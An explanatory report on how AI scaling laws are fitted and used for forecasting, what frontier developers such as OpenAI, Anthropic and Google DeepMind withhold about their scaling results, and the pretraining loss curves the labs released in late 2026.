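# Unpublished scaling results at frontier AI developers and what public scaling research can still forecast

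## How scaling laws are fitted and used to forecast

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula fitted to training runs that relates a model's error, or some other score, to its size, training data or the computing power used to train it. Developers of large language models use these formulas to estimate how good a model will be before they pay to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made the idea famous in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and found that error fell smoothly as size, data and computing power grew, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude.

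Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models of their time. They fit curves like these to their own models and keep most of the results private. Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs "rarely share this kind of data". Outsiders who want to forecast the next frontier model therefore rely mainly on public research, most of it on much smaller models. How well they can forecast it depends on what a scaling law predicts and what it leaves out.

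### Loss and compute

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model goes through a very large body of text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It can continue a text, but it has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

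The usual measure of a base model is its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to each correct next token. If, with invented numbers, the model gave "really" a probability of 1/8, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4, the negative logarithms would be 2.079, 0.693 and 1.386, and the loss would be 1.386. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

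The number is easier to read when turned back into a probability. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives e^(−1.386) = 0.25. That is the geometric mean of the three probabilities: their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 1/64 is 1/4. This works for any text, because an average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean:

e^(−L) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A fall in loss of 0.1 looks negligible on a chart, but it means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens rose by about 10.5 percent. Confident mistakes lower this mean sharply. A single correct token to which the model gave a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the sum before averaging, about as much as ten tokens at even odds.

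Loss can also be read as a measure of compression. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because an efficient code gives short strings to likely tokens and long strings to unlikely ones. With the probabilities above, the three tokens need 3 bits, 1 bit and 2 bits. The average of 2 bits is the same as a loss of 1.386, expressed in different units.

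A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing which text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) produced it. Loss is lower when the text is more predictable and higher when the tokens are longer, because longer tokens are harder to guess. Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and have no fundamental meaning. Two developers' losses on different private test sets therefore can't be compared directly.

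Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb gives it from two other numbers:

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues show where the six comes from. To make a prediction, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so two operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, which adds four. The rule leaves out some smaller costs, such as the part of the calculation that grows with the length of the context.

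Training compute in FLOP is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, and DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla is a good check of this rule. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, who built it, were aiming for a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022).

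### The two standard formulas

The simpler formula has compute as its only input:

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

Here L is the predicted loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes if the fitted law is right. Some irreducible loss has to exist because text is not fully predictable. The other term, aC^(−b), is the reducible loss. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows, so ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^(−b). OpenAI used this form for GPT-4, although the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has no minus sign in front of the exponent, so its b is negative.

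Kaplan and colleagues had fitted their curves without the constant c, though they noted that the loss would have to flatten out eventually. Their exponent for compute was about 0.050, so on their curve each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent.

Hoffmann and colleagues separated the two things that compute pays for, a larger model and more data:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

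N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as before. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor of that kind of text would have. The term A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

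*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a full set of constants for C4, a public collection of web text: E is 1.869, A is 521, B is 1,488, and α and β are both 0.353. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training length, the three terms are 1.869, 0.078 and 0.077, giving a loss of about 2.02. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used roughly the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives it a smaller size penalty, 0.048, but a larger data penalty, 0.133, for a total of 2.05. Because the constants were fitted to a different dataset, these totals are not the losses DeepMind measured, but they show why Hoffmann and colleagues concluded, against Kaplan and colleagues, that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text.

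For each compute budget there is a best split between parameters and tokens, which is about 20 tokens per parameter with the C4 constants. If a developer always trains at this split, L(N,D) reduces to L(C), with c = E and b = αβ/(α + β), or 0.176 for the same constants. Fitting L(N,D) takes more experiments. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) notes that L(C) needs only the best loss at each level of compute, while L(N,D) needs near-optimal losses across a broad range of model sizes and data amounts.

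### Fitting a law step by step

Forecasting a large model's performance starts with a ladder, a set of small models that share its training recipe. The recipe is the architecture, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), the data and the settings. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used 16 models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, four sizes at four data amounts each, to predict the performance of two larger models. The first had 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, and the second had 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. Together, the 16 runs used 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 3.2 percent of the first target's compute and 1.3 percent of the second's.

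Some settings have to change with size even when the recipe stays the same. The learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, normally falls during a run, and the ladder's researchers matched that decline to the length of each run. A long run stopped halfway, with its learning rate still high, has a worse loss than a run planned for the shorter length. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to this effect.

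When plotted on ordinary axes, the loss drops steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss falls along a straight line with slope −b. Most papers use logarithmic axes, and the straight line can make progress look easier than it is. Wolfe stresses in *Scaling Laws for LLMs* that each further improvement gets exponentially harder to achieve.

A ladder of three models is small enough to fit by hand. The losses below are calculated from the C4 constants and rounded to two decimals, so the ladder is made up but has a realistic shape.

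| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Drop from the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.95 | |
| 10²⁰ | 2.59 | 0.36 |
| 10²¹ | 2.35 | 0.24 |

The second drop is two thirds of the first. If L(C) is the right formula, each further tenfold increase in C will reduce the loss by two thirds as much as the one before, so the next drops will be 0.16, 0.107 and so on. The remaining drops add up to 0.48, so the irreducible loss is 2.35 − 0.48 = 1.87. Solving 10^(−b) = 2/3 gives the exponent, b = 0.176.

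A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses 1,000 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, a ratio called the extrapolation factor. After these three tenfold increases in compute, the reducible loss should be 0.48 × (2/3)³, or 0.14, and the total loss 2.01.

This forecast is very sensitive to small errors in the runs it is fitted to. If the middle run had come out at 2.60 instead of 2.59, just because of its random starting values, the drops would be 0.35 and 0.25, the estimated irreducible loss would be about 1.73, and the prediction for the large run would fall to 1.95. An error of 0.01 in one small run would therefore change the forecast by 0.06, nearly as much as the 0.07 reduction in loss from the last tenfold increase in compute, from 10²³ to 10²⁴.

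For this reason, researchers fit the curve to more than three runs. When there are more runs than unknown constants, no curve goes through every point, so a computer searches for the constants that give the smallest overall error. Hoffmann and colleagues had over 400 runs. They compared the logarithms of predicted and measured loss and scored the differences with the Huber loss, which counts large misses less heavily than squaring them would, so that one odd run has less effect on the curve. They also started the search from many different guesses, since it can get stuck on a poor answer.

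In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected losses from 485 published models and used them to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws. Predictions were generally best when the fitted models were close in size to the target. But runs that differed only in random seed varied enough that several small models were sometimes more useful than one large one. Adding losses from partway through a run also made predictions substantially more accurate, which is in slight tension with the warning from Hoffmann and colleagues about runs stopped halfway.

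The last step is to train the large model and compare the result with the forecast. A close fit to the smaller runs is weak evidence for a formula, because one with three or five free constants can closely fit many different datasets. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) argues that the test of a loss formula is whether it can predict runs with more compute than any used to fit it. The prediction should also be recorded before the result is known, as OpenAI's was for GPT-4.

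### Why developers do this before a large run

Hoffmann and colleagues note that a developer can typically afford to train a model of the largest size only once, so a bad choice of size or learning rate can't be fixed in a second run. An engineer can try fifty settings on a small model and keep the best, but has to find the large model's settings another way. A ladder of smaller training runs can provide them for a percent or two of the cost of the final run.

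The classic use of scaling laws is to choose between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from their fitted curves that the best use of Gopher's compute budget was a model about a quarter the size, trained on about four times the data. They trained Chinchilla to test this. It beat Gopher on a large range of tasks and, because it was smaller, also took less compute to run.

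Developers can compare recipes in the same way. To test a new architecture, a team trains one ladder with the old recipe and one with the new, then compares how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. If the new recipe needs half as much, its compute-efficiency multiplier is 2. On the C4 curve, that cuts reducible loss by 11 or 12 percent for the same compute. But the two curves may have different slopes, in which case the multiplier changes with scale. A trick that helps small models may do nothing for large ones, and a developer that has paid to find this out knows something its competitors would like to know.

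A forecast is also useful during the training run. If the large model's loss ends up well above the curve, either something broke at scale or the curve was wrong. Without a curve, engineers would have no way of noticing that something had broken.

### From a base model to a finished one

The models people use have also gone through post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good answers or actions, such as writing code that passes its tests. Kaplan credits RL with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Raschka instead says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. On either account, pretraining loss describes only the base model, so two products built on the same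 base model have the same pretraining loss even if one received a lot of RL and the other very little.

Comparing finished models requires a different measure, and the most important one for forecasting is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organization Epoch AI computes it from scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which resembles how examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, in which a statistical fit gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on one common scale. The fit also gives each benchmark a slope, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark with a difficulty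 of 145.4, a model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25 percent and one with an ECI of 150 about 72 percent.

The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, then places every other model relative to these two. One of its tables lists GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, at about 159. The index is calculated only from benchmark scores, not from compute, model size or release date, so forecasters have to establish any relation between ECI and compute separately.

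### The argument behind a public forecast

An outsider who wants to predict a frontier model's abilities must extrapolate from small public experiments to a finished private product. This inference has five premises.

1. Curves fitted to small runs predict the loss of large ones. The formulas above fit the runs that went into them, but a frontier run lies far beyond the largest run in most public fits, and the example with three runs shows how a small error grows on the way.

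2. Public recipes improve with compute as private ones do. Choshen and colleagues found that families of models differ in how they scale, though often so little that one model from a new family, plus constants borrowed from other families, was enough for a prediction. Their families were ones with published results. A forecaster has to assume that the same holds for recipes nobody outside the company has seen.

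3. Loss predicts capability. Kaplan writes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and people want to know about particular abilities, such as whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software.

4. Forecasters can predict the gains from RL. Pretraining loss contains no information about them, and they may be large: according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the recent acceleration in capabilities roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a growing focus on RL at frontier labs.

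5. Outsiders know how much compute frontier developers use. L(C) is no help without a value for C, and a reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* suggests that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. With the C4 exponent, a forecaster who overestimates compute by a factor of three will predict a reducible loss about 18 percent too low, even if the curve is perfect.

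## What frontier developers measure but do not publish

Most of the compute AI labs pay for goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so the models they release are a small sample of what they have trained. An unpublished scaling result is anything a developer has learned about scaling from this work that outsiders can't see. It can be a fit, a prediction, the outcome of a prediction or a failed experiment.

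### Five kinds of missing result

A developer that has fitted L(C) to its own models knows the curve's exponent and irreducible loss. Outsiders have to take these constants from a public fit, such as the one for C4, and a small difference in the exponent matters over a long extrapolation. With the C4 exponent of 0.176, a thousandfold increase in compute leaves 30 percent of the reducible loss, while an exponent of 0.20 would leave 25 percent.

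Developers also know what they predicted before each large run and how the results compared. A list of ten such predictions and their results, including the misses, would be more useful to a forecaster than another scaling curve because it would show how large the errors tend to be. Without such a list, a forecaster can extrapolate to the next model but has little basis for setting error bars.

Reinforcement learning (RL) curves show how a model's score rises with the compute used for RL. Developers have published a few of them, some with no numbers on the compute axis. An outsider can't tell from such a chart whether a new model does better because its developer used more RL compute or found a better method. The difference matters for forecasting because a developer that has just increased its RL compute tenfold can't repeat that increase many times.

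A developer gets its compute-efficiency multipliers by comparing recipes. An outsider who knows a model's compute but not these multipliers will underrate the model if its recipe has improved. Experiments on small public models are a poor substitute, because multipliers can change with scale. Epoch AI cites the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, as an innovation that saves more compute in larger runs.

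Developers also leave failures unpublished, such as a technique that stopped working at scale or a large run that ended well above the loss predicted by its scaling curve. Competitors who don't hear of a failure may pay to repeat it, and forecasters lose evidence of how often scaling goes wrong.

A developer can withhold its scaling fits and still disclose a particular model's training compute, size and data, or publish the fits and withhold those details. The details describe one model, while a fit describes a relationship across many, and readers need both the fitted curve and the model's compute to place the model on the curve. Because training compute (C) is related to parameters (N) and training tokens (D) by C ≈ 6ND, readers can estimate compute if a developer publishes the other two. A developer that wants to hide compute must therefore also withhold at least one of them.

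### From the scaling papers to GPT-4

The early scaling papers left out little. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published their exponents and constants. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published their fits along with Chinchilla's size and number of training tokens, from which anyone can calculate its training compute. Because Kaplan and colleagues had described their experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues could show where the earlier paper had gone wrong.

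OpenAI broke with this in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* withheld details of the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Yet its section on predictable scaling remains some of the best public evidence that a frontier developer can forecast a large model's performance from much smaller ones.

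OpenAI's main prediction was GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. It trained smaller models with the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses, where C is training compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and reports that it matched the final loss with high accuracy.

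The chart of this result has a hidden scale. Its horizontal axis shows compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 sits at 1 and nobody can read off a number of FLOP. This conceals less than it seems to. Write C₄ for GPT-4's compute and x for the fraction C/C₄. Then:

L = aC^b + c = (aC₄^b)x^b + c

The exponent b and the irreducible loss c are the same on both scales, so a reader can estimate them by measuring the points on the chart, although small errors in reading the points will cause larger errors in c. The reader can't separate a from C₄, so they can roughly estimate the loss that the same recipe would have reached with ten times GPT-4's compute, but not with 10²⁶ FLOP. The loss is also of limited use elsewhere because only OpenAI has the code on which it was measured.

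OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write programs. HumanEval is a public set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The formula this time was:

−mean[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

Like a loss, the left side is zero if the model always succeeds and grows as success becomes rarer. The positive constants α and k must be fitted. In a hypothetical example, if the geometric mean of the pass rates rose from 10 percent to 50 percent over a thousandfold increase in compute, k would be about 0.17.

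OpenAI also extrapolated by a factor of a thousand here. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It published the chart for only the third easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other five groups did almost as well, with the main exception that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

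OpenAI's method required problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, because it could not estimate a pass rate for the others. It therefore can't forecast when a model will first solve a problem that every smaller model in its family fails, which is what people usually mean when they ask about new capabilities.

OpenAI disclosed one kind of result that it found hard to predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Among smaller models, performance had fallen as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have suggested that GPT-4 would do badly.

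| Result | What OpenAI published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on internal code | The formula, and a chart with compute as a fraction of GPT-4's | The constants, the compute in FLOP and the code itself |
| Pass rate on HumanEval | The formula, and a chart for one of six groups of problems | The constants, the other five charts and a forecast for the 15 hardest problems |
| Hindsight Neglect | The accuracy of GPT-4 and of smaller models | Any forecast from before training |

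OpenAI says it registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished, but readers can't verify this because it published them together with the results. It also claims success only for "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance. In its section on predictable scaling, OpenAI mentions missed forecasts only for the easiest coding problems, and readers can't know whether there were others.

OpenAI also wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training future large models, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Work on loss clearly continued inside the company. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among the team that trained that model, quotes a participant who still regarded the internal codebase as the best held-out test. It also quotes a remark that test loss is predictable. That remark is much less informative than the 2023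 chart because it comes with no prediction to compare with a result.

### Publication rules after GPT-4

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). The changes made it harder to publish work that could reveal commercially valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in Google's products. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." DeepMind replied that it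 remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the latest period covered by *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, their analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. At that pace, a scaling result would be three or four releases old by the end of a six-month embargo.

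Developers also document their finished models less than they used to. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, although it let anyone download the model's parameters, and that Google was so late with its report on Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers took an interest.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic survey of disclosure, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a kind of information that a developer could make public. None of the indicators requires a company to publish scaling-law fits, but nine concern compute, including the amounts used in the final training run and in research and development. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero out of nine on these, and Google scored one. All three scored zero on the five indicators for the properties of their training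 data, such as its size.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. That overstates the change in the companies' behavior, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made several old ones stricter. A clearer sign of a retreat is that only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page. AI21 Labs, which disclosed a training compute of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024, also gave no figure in 2025.

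Wan and colleagues also found that developers were most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute. This is especially bad for forecasting because the missing points are concentrated at the high-compute end of the curve, which matters most for predicting the next model.

### Why developers keep results private

Competition is the reason developers state most plainly for not publishing. When Pachocki released OpenAI's pretraining losses in November 2026, he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but argued that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their investment in compute as a core advantage over rivals. They also cite copyright lawsuits as a reason for not disclosing training data, though that doesn't explain why a company would withhold a scaling exponent.

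The safety argument is less clear, because OpenAI did not explain in 2023 what it meant by safety implications. One worry is that a detailed recipe could help someone build a powerful model for harmful purposes. Another is that publishing would speed up rivals and leave less time to make such models safe. Anthropic cited the risk of accelerating other developers in 2026 when it redacted evidence from a review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

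Both arguments are much stronger for some results than for others. A rival could learn what to build from a comparison of recipes, but would learn very little about how to build anything from a prediction and its outcome plotted on a scale like the one in the GPT-4 chart. OpenAI published such a chart in 2023 while keeping the recipe secret. Pachocki's concern still applies, because a series of these charts would show competitors how fast a company was improving.

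According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, companies now keep work private that they might once have shared, which holds back the exchange of ideas that helped the field grow. The chief executive of the startup Iris.ai similarly told The Next Web that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation. The complaint could be right even though smaller companies have an obvious interest in free research from larger ones.

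A second objection follows from OpenAI's own reasoning. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that accurate prediction of future capabilities is important for safety. If so, a government preparing for the next generation of models also needs the forecasts, and it can't use those the company keeps private.

Market pressure doesn't force every company to be silent, either. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, both satisfied all nine compute indicators in the transparency index. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the variation is due to each organization's choices. IBM is a weak precedent for OpenAI, though. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a company that isn't competing at the frontier gives away less when it describes how it trains.

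### How quickly secrets leak

Secrecy would matter less if private results soon became common knowledge. Cloutier and colleagues write that "nothing stays secret forever" and describe a cycle in which a frontier lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and other labs then identify the key advances, reverse-engineer them and close the gap. By their benchmarks, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and only 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They see the time to catch up halving with each era.

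The trend rests on three eras and depends on the choice of starting model. Matching OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, took 6 months. Cloutier and colleagues warn that developers can train for public benchmarks, and they still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work to an open model with a higher score. The bigger problem is that their evidence is about capabilities, and a lab can copy part of what a frontier model does by training on its outputs (distillation) without learning anything about its developer's loss curve.

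Researchers who change employers carry more detailed knowledge. Nolan reports, citing data from the firm Zeki, that of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, was among those who moved to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's publication rules may have made the lab less attractive to research-minded staff. If so, secrecy about papers could be causing know-how to leak faster through departing staff. But most of these people take what they know from one secretive company to another, so Anthropic may learn a lot about Google's scaling curves without any of it reaching the public.

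Epoch AI examines whether labs with a tenth of the compute can keep up by copying. It lists gossip, staff moves and reconstruction from public information as ways for know-how to spread, and gives two examples of reconstruction. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of o1. Just knowing that something is possible also helps, because other labs then put more effort into trying it.

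Still, Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that, despite leaks, they still have to find out for themselves what works. This evidence isn't decisive, because some of those experiments must test their own ideas. But if the frontier labs' results were circulating freely, rivals with less compute would probably skip more of these experiments.

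The public learns more from papers on open-weight models than from staff moves. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, for example, has introduced methods that outsiders can study and use. Epoch AI points out that the big labs read this literature too, so a published method may well be in use at a frontier lab. Outsiders cannot tell which methods a frontier lab adopted, which it tried and dropped, and which it had already improved on.

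The information that reaches the public from inside frontier labs is often too vague to use in a forecast. Interconnects' *Scaling realities*, a newsletter post written before GPT-5's release, relays that nobody inside the labs was reporting an end to scaling laws. It adds that, if anything, the curves were bending slightly away from a straight line, and labs were straightening them by spending more. That may have been accurate, but a forecaster would need to know how much the curves were bending, from what level of compute and on which test.

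### Failures that leave no trace

Publication bias is the distortion that arises when researchers publish their successes but not their failures. If developers publish only the scaling predictions that come true, the public record will be perfect whether their real success rate is 95 percent or 40 percent. The GPT-4 prediction shows that a developer can extrapolate correctly across a factor of 10,000, but it gives little idea how often such predictions succeed.

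Developers also withhold their best results, since a developer that finds a much more compute-efficient training recipe has the most to lose by publishing it. These omissions make the public record too pessimistic about the frontier, and outsiders can't assume that this cancels out the excessive optimism about scaling that comes from unpublished failures.

A failed attempt to train a larger model is especially hard to see from outside, because the company can choose not to release the model. OpenAI's record between 2023 and 2025 shows how little outsiders can learn about such failures. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that headlines in the fall of 2024 declared scaling dead, and that many people took the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 the following February as confirmation. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) calls it basically common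 knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years.

OpenAI's 2026 figures fit this story. In them, the base model of GPT-5.2 is hardly better than that of GPT-4, which is almost three years older, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. But the figures also fit the explanation of Cloutier and colleagues, who attribute the slow progress of that period mostly to OpenAI's priorities, since it built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter. A company that tried to train much better base models and failed could have released the same series of models as one that spent its compute on other things. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts because only a failure would be evidence about the limits of scaling. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing which large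 runs OpenAI started and abandoned, and OpenAI has not published that information.

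## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026

OpenAI gave up some of this secrecy on November 22, 2026, when Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. His chart runs from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model that OpenAI had not released. Anthropic replied with its own loss curve on December 4.

Pachocki published because of a safety proposal. In Kaplan's summary, labs would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Labs can hardly agree on a limit for loss without sharing their losses.

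### OpenAI's 13 base models

OpenAI scored all the models on one fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. The table below gives seven of the losses. The losses for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the unnamed 2026 model are Pachocki's rounded figures, taken from the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other four come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report.

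| Model | Year | Loss of its base model | Geometric mean probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| First model with major results in mathematics | 2026 | 0.76 | 46.8% |

The last column is e^(−loss), which is e^(−0.91) = 0.403 for GPT-4 and e^(−0.76) = 0.468 for the 2026 model. This gain of six or seven percentage points, made over more than three years, compounds with every token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the newer model would typically give the correct sequence a probability about three million times higher (e^(100 × 0.15)). Used as a compressor, it would need 1.10 bits per token where GPT-4 needed 1.31, so its file for the same code would be about a sixth smaller.

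Nearly all of this gain came in 2026. GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08 within months, but GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all stayed within 0.01 of GPT-4, and GPT-5.2 was hardly better at the end of 2025. GPT-4.5, a larger model, did better in February 2025, but OpenAI's next models went back to the old level. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.5, more than a year later, scored about the same as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's finished products still improved a great deal during the flat years, because reinforcement learning can add ability while leaving the loss almost unchanged. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does not lower the loss either.

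The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and soon went below 0.8. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI had released a large batch of such results on October 6, all from an internal model and many with computer-checked proofs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI didn't give that model's loss at the time. Based on the labels on Pachocki's chart, gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, was the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

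Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as losses fall to between about 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks another rapid series of fundamental pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. The loss range includes 0.693, where the geometric mean probability reaches one half, but there is no known reason to expect anything special there. As Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked, nobody had predicted which earlier capabilities would appear at which loss.

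### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses despite his reservations about loss as a limit, mainly that models with almost the same loss can differ widely in capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a curve that runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The November model has a much lower loss than the models before it.

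Each company measured its losses on its own code, so according to oaoage's account of Kaplan's reply, readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their values. The slopes also depend on token length, however. If Anthropic's tokens were 10 percent longer than OpenAI's, equally good models would have losses about 10 percent higher and a slope about 10 percent steeper. It is safer to compare how much faster each company's loss is falling than it used to, because a constant factor like this cancels out.

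### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR, the evaluation organization, asked that question about OpenAI two days after Pachocki's post. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

L(t) = k − 0.022(t − t₀) before the break

L(t) = k − 0.156(t − t₀) after the break

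Here t is the release date in years, t₀ is the date of the break (February 2026), and k is the loss at that point. The second slope is 7.1 times the first. Lowering its loss by 0.15 would have taken OpenAI almost seven years at the old rate and would take just under one at the new rate. Cotra and colleagues left the unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the acceleration does not depend on it.

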